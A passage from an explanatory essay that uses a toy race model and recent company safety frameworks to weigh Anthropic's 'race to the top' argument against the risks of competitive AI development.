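| Behind by 0.2 | Whatever it takes to win | The rival | 0.2 | 80% |
| Behind by 0.2 | Keeps precautions at 0.9 | The rival | 1 | 0% |

When Larch insists on winning, its concern for safety makes no difference, because it can be only as careful as its rival allows. When Larch is prepared to lose, the world is much safer, and it is safest when Larch is in second place and the leader has no reason to hurry. This contradicts the remark Calvin quoted from Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". The zero in the last row is an artefact, because it requires a leader that wants to avoid disaster and knows how to, and no reckless third company close enough behind to put the leader back under pressure.

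Amodei's race to the top is an answer to models like this one, which assume that a company can influence its rivals only by frightening them. If he is right, a careful company also makes precautions less of a burden and more profitable for everyone. In the model, if each unit of precaution slowed a company half as much, the gap of 0.2 would let the leader take precautions of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. Halving the runner-up's enmity would reduce the risk by the same amount. Making precautions less of a burden would help whichever company was in front.

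The evidence on whether this has happened among the real companies is mixed. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published their own frameworks over the next year and a half. This suggests influence, but governments were also asking for such documents, and the Future of Life Institute links the latest and fullest versions to legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. FAR.AI's result suggests that publishing a method is not enough to make competitors adopt it. Every weakness it found in Google's and xAI's models had a known defence that other companies had described publicly and were already using, yet the two companies had still not closed the gap by July.

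If rivals copied Anthropic's promises, they may also have felt freer to weaken their own when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, though nobody has established who followed whom. Being at the front also has drawbacks that the founding argument tends to leave out. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI twice as fast as last year. Every competitor that wants to keep up has to respond, including those that would rather have spent the time on safety. If, as Amodei says, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, Anthropic could slow down somewhat without losing all of its influence.
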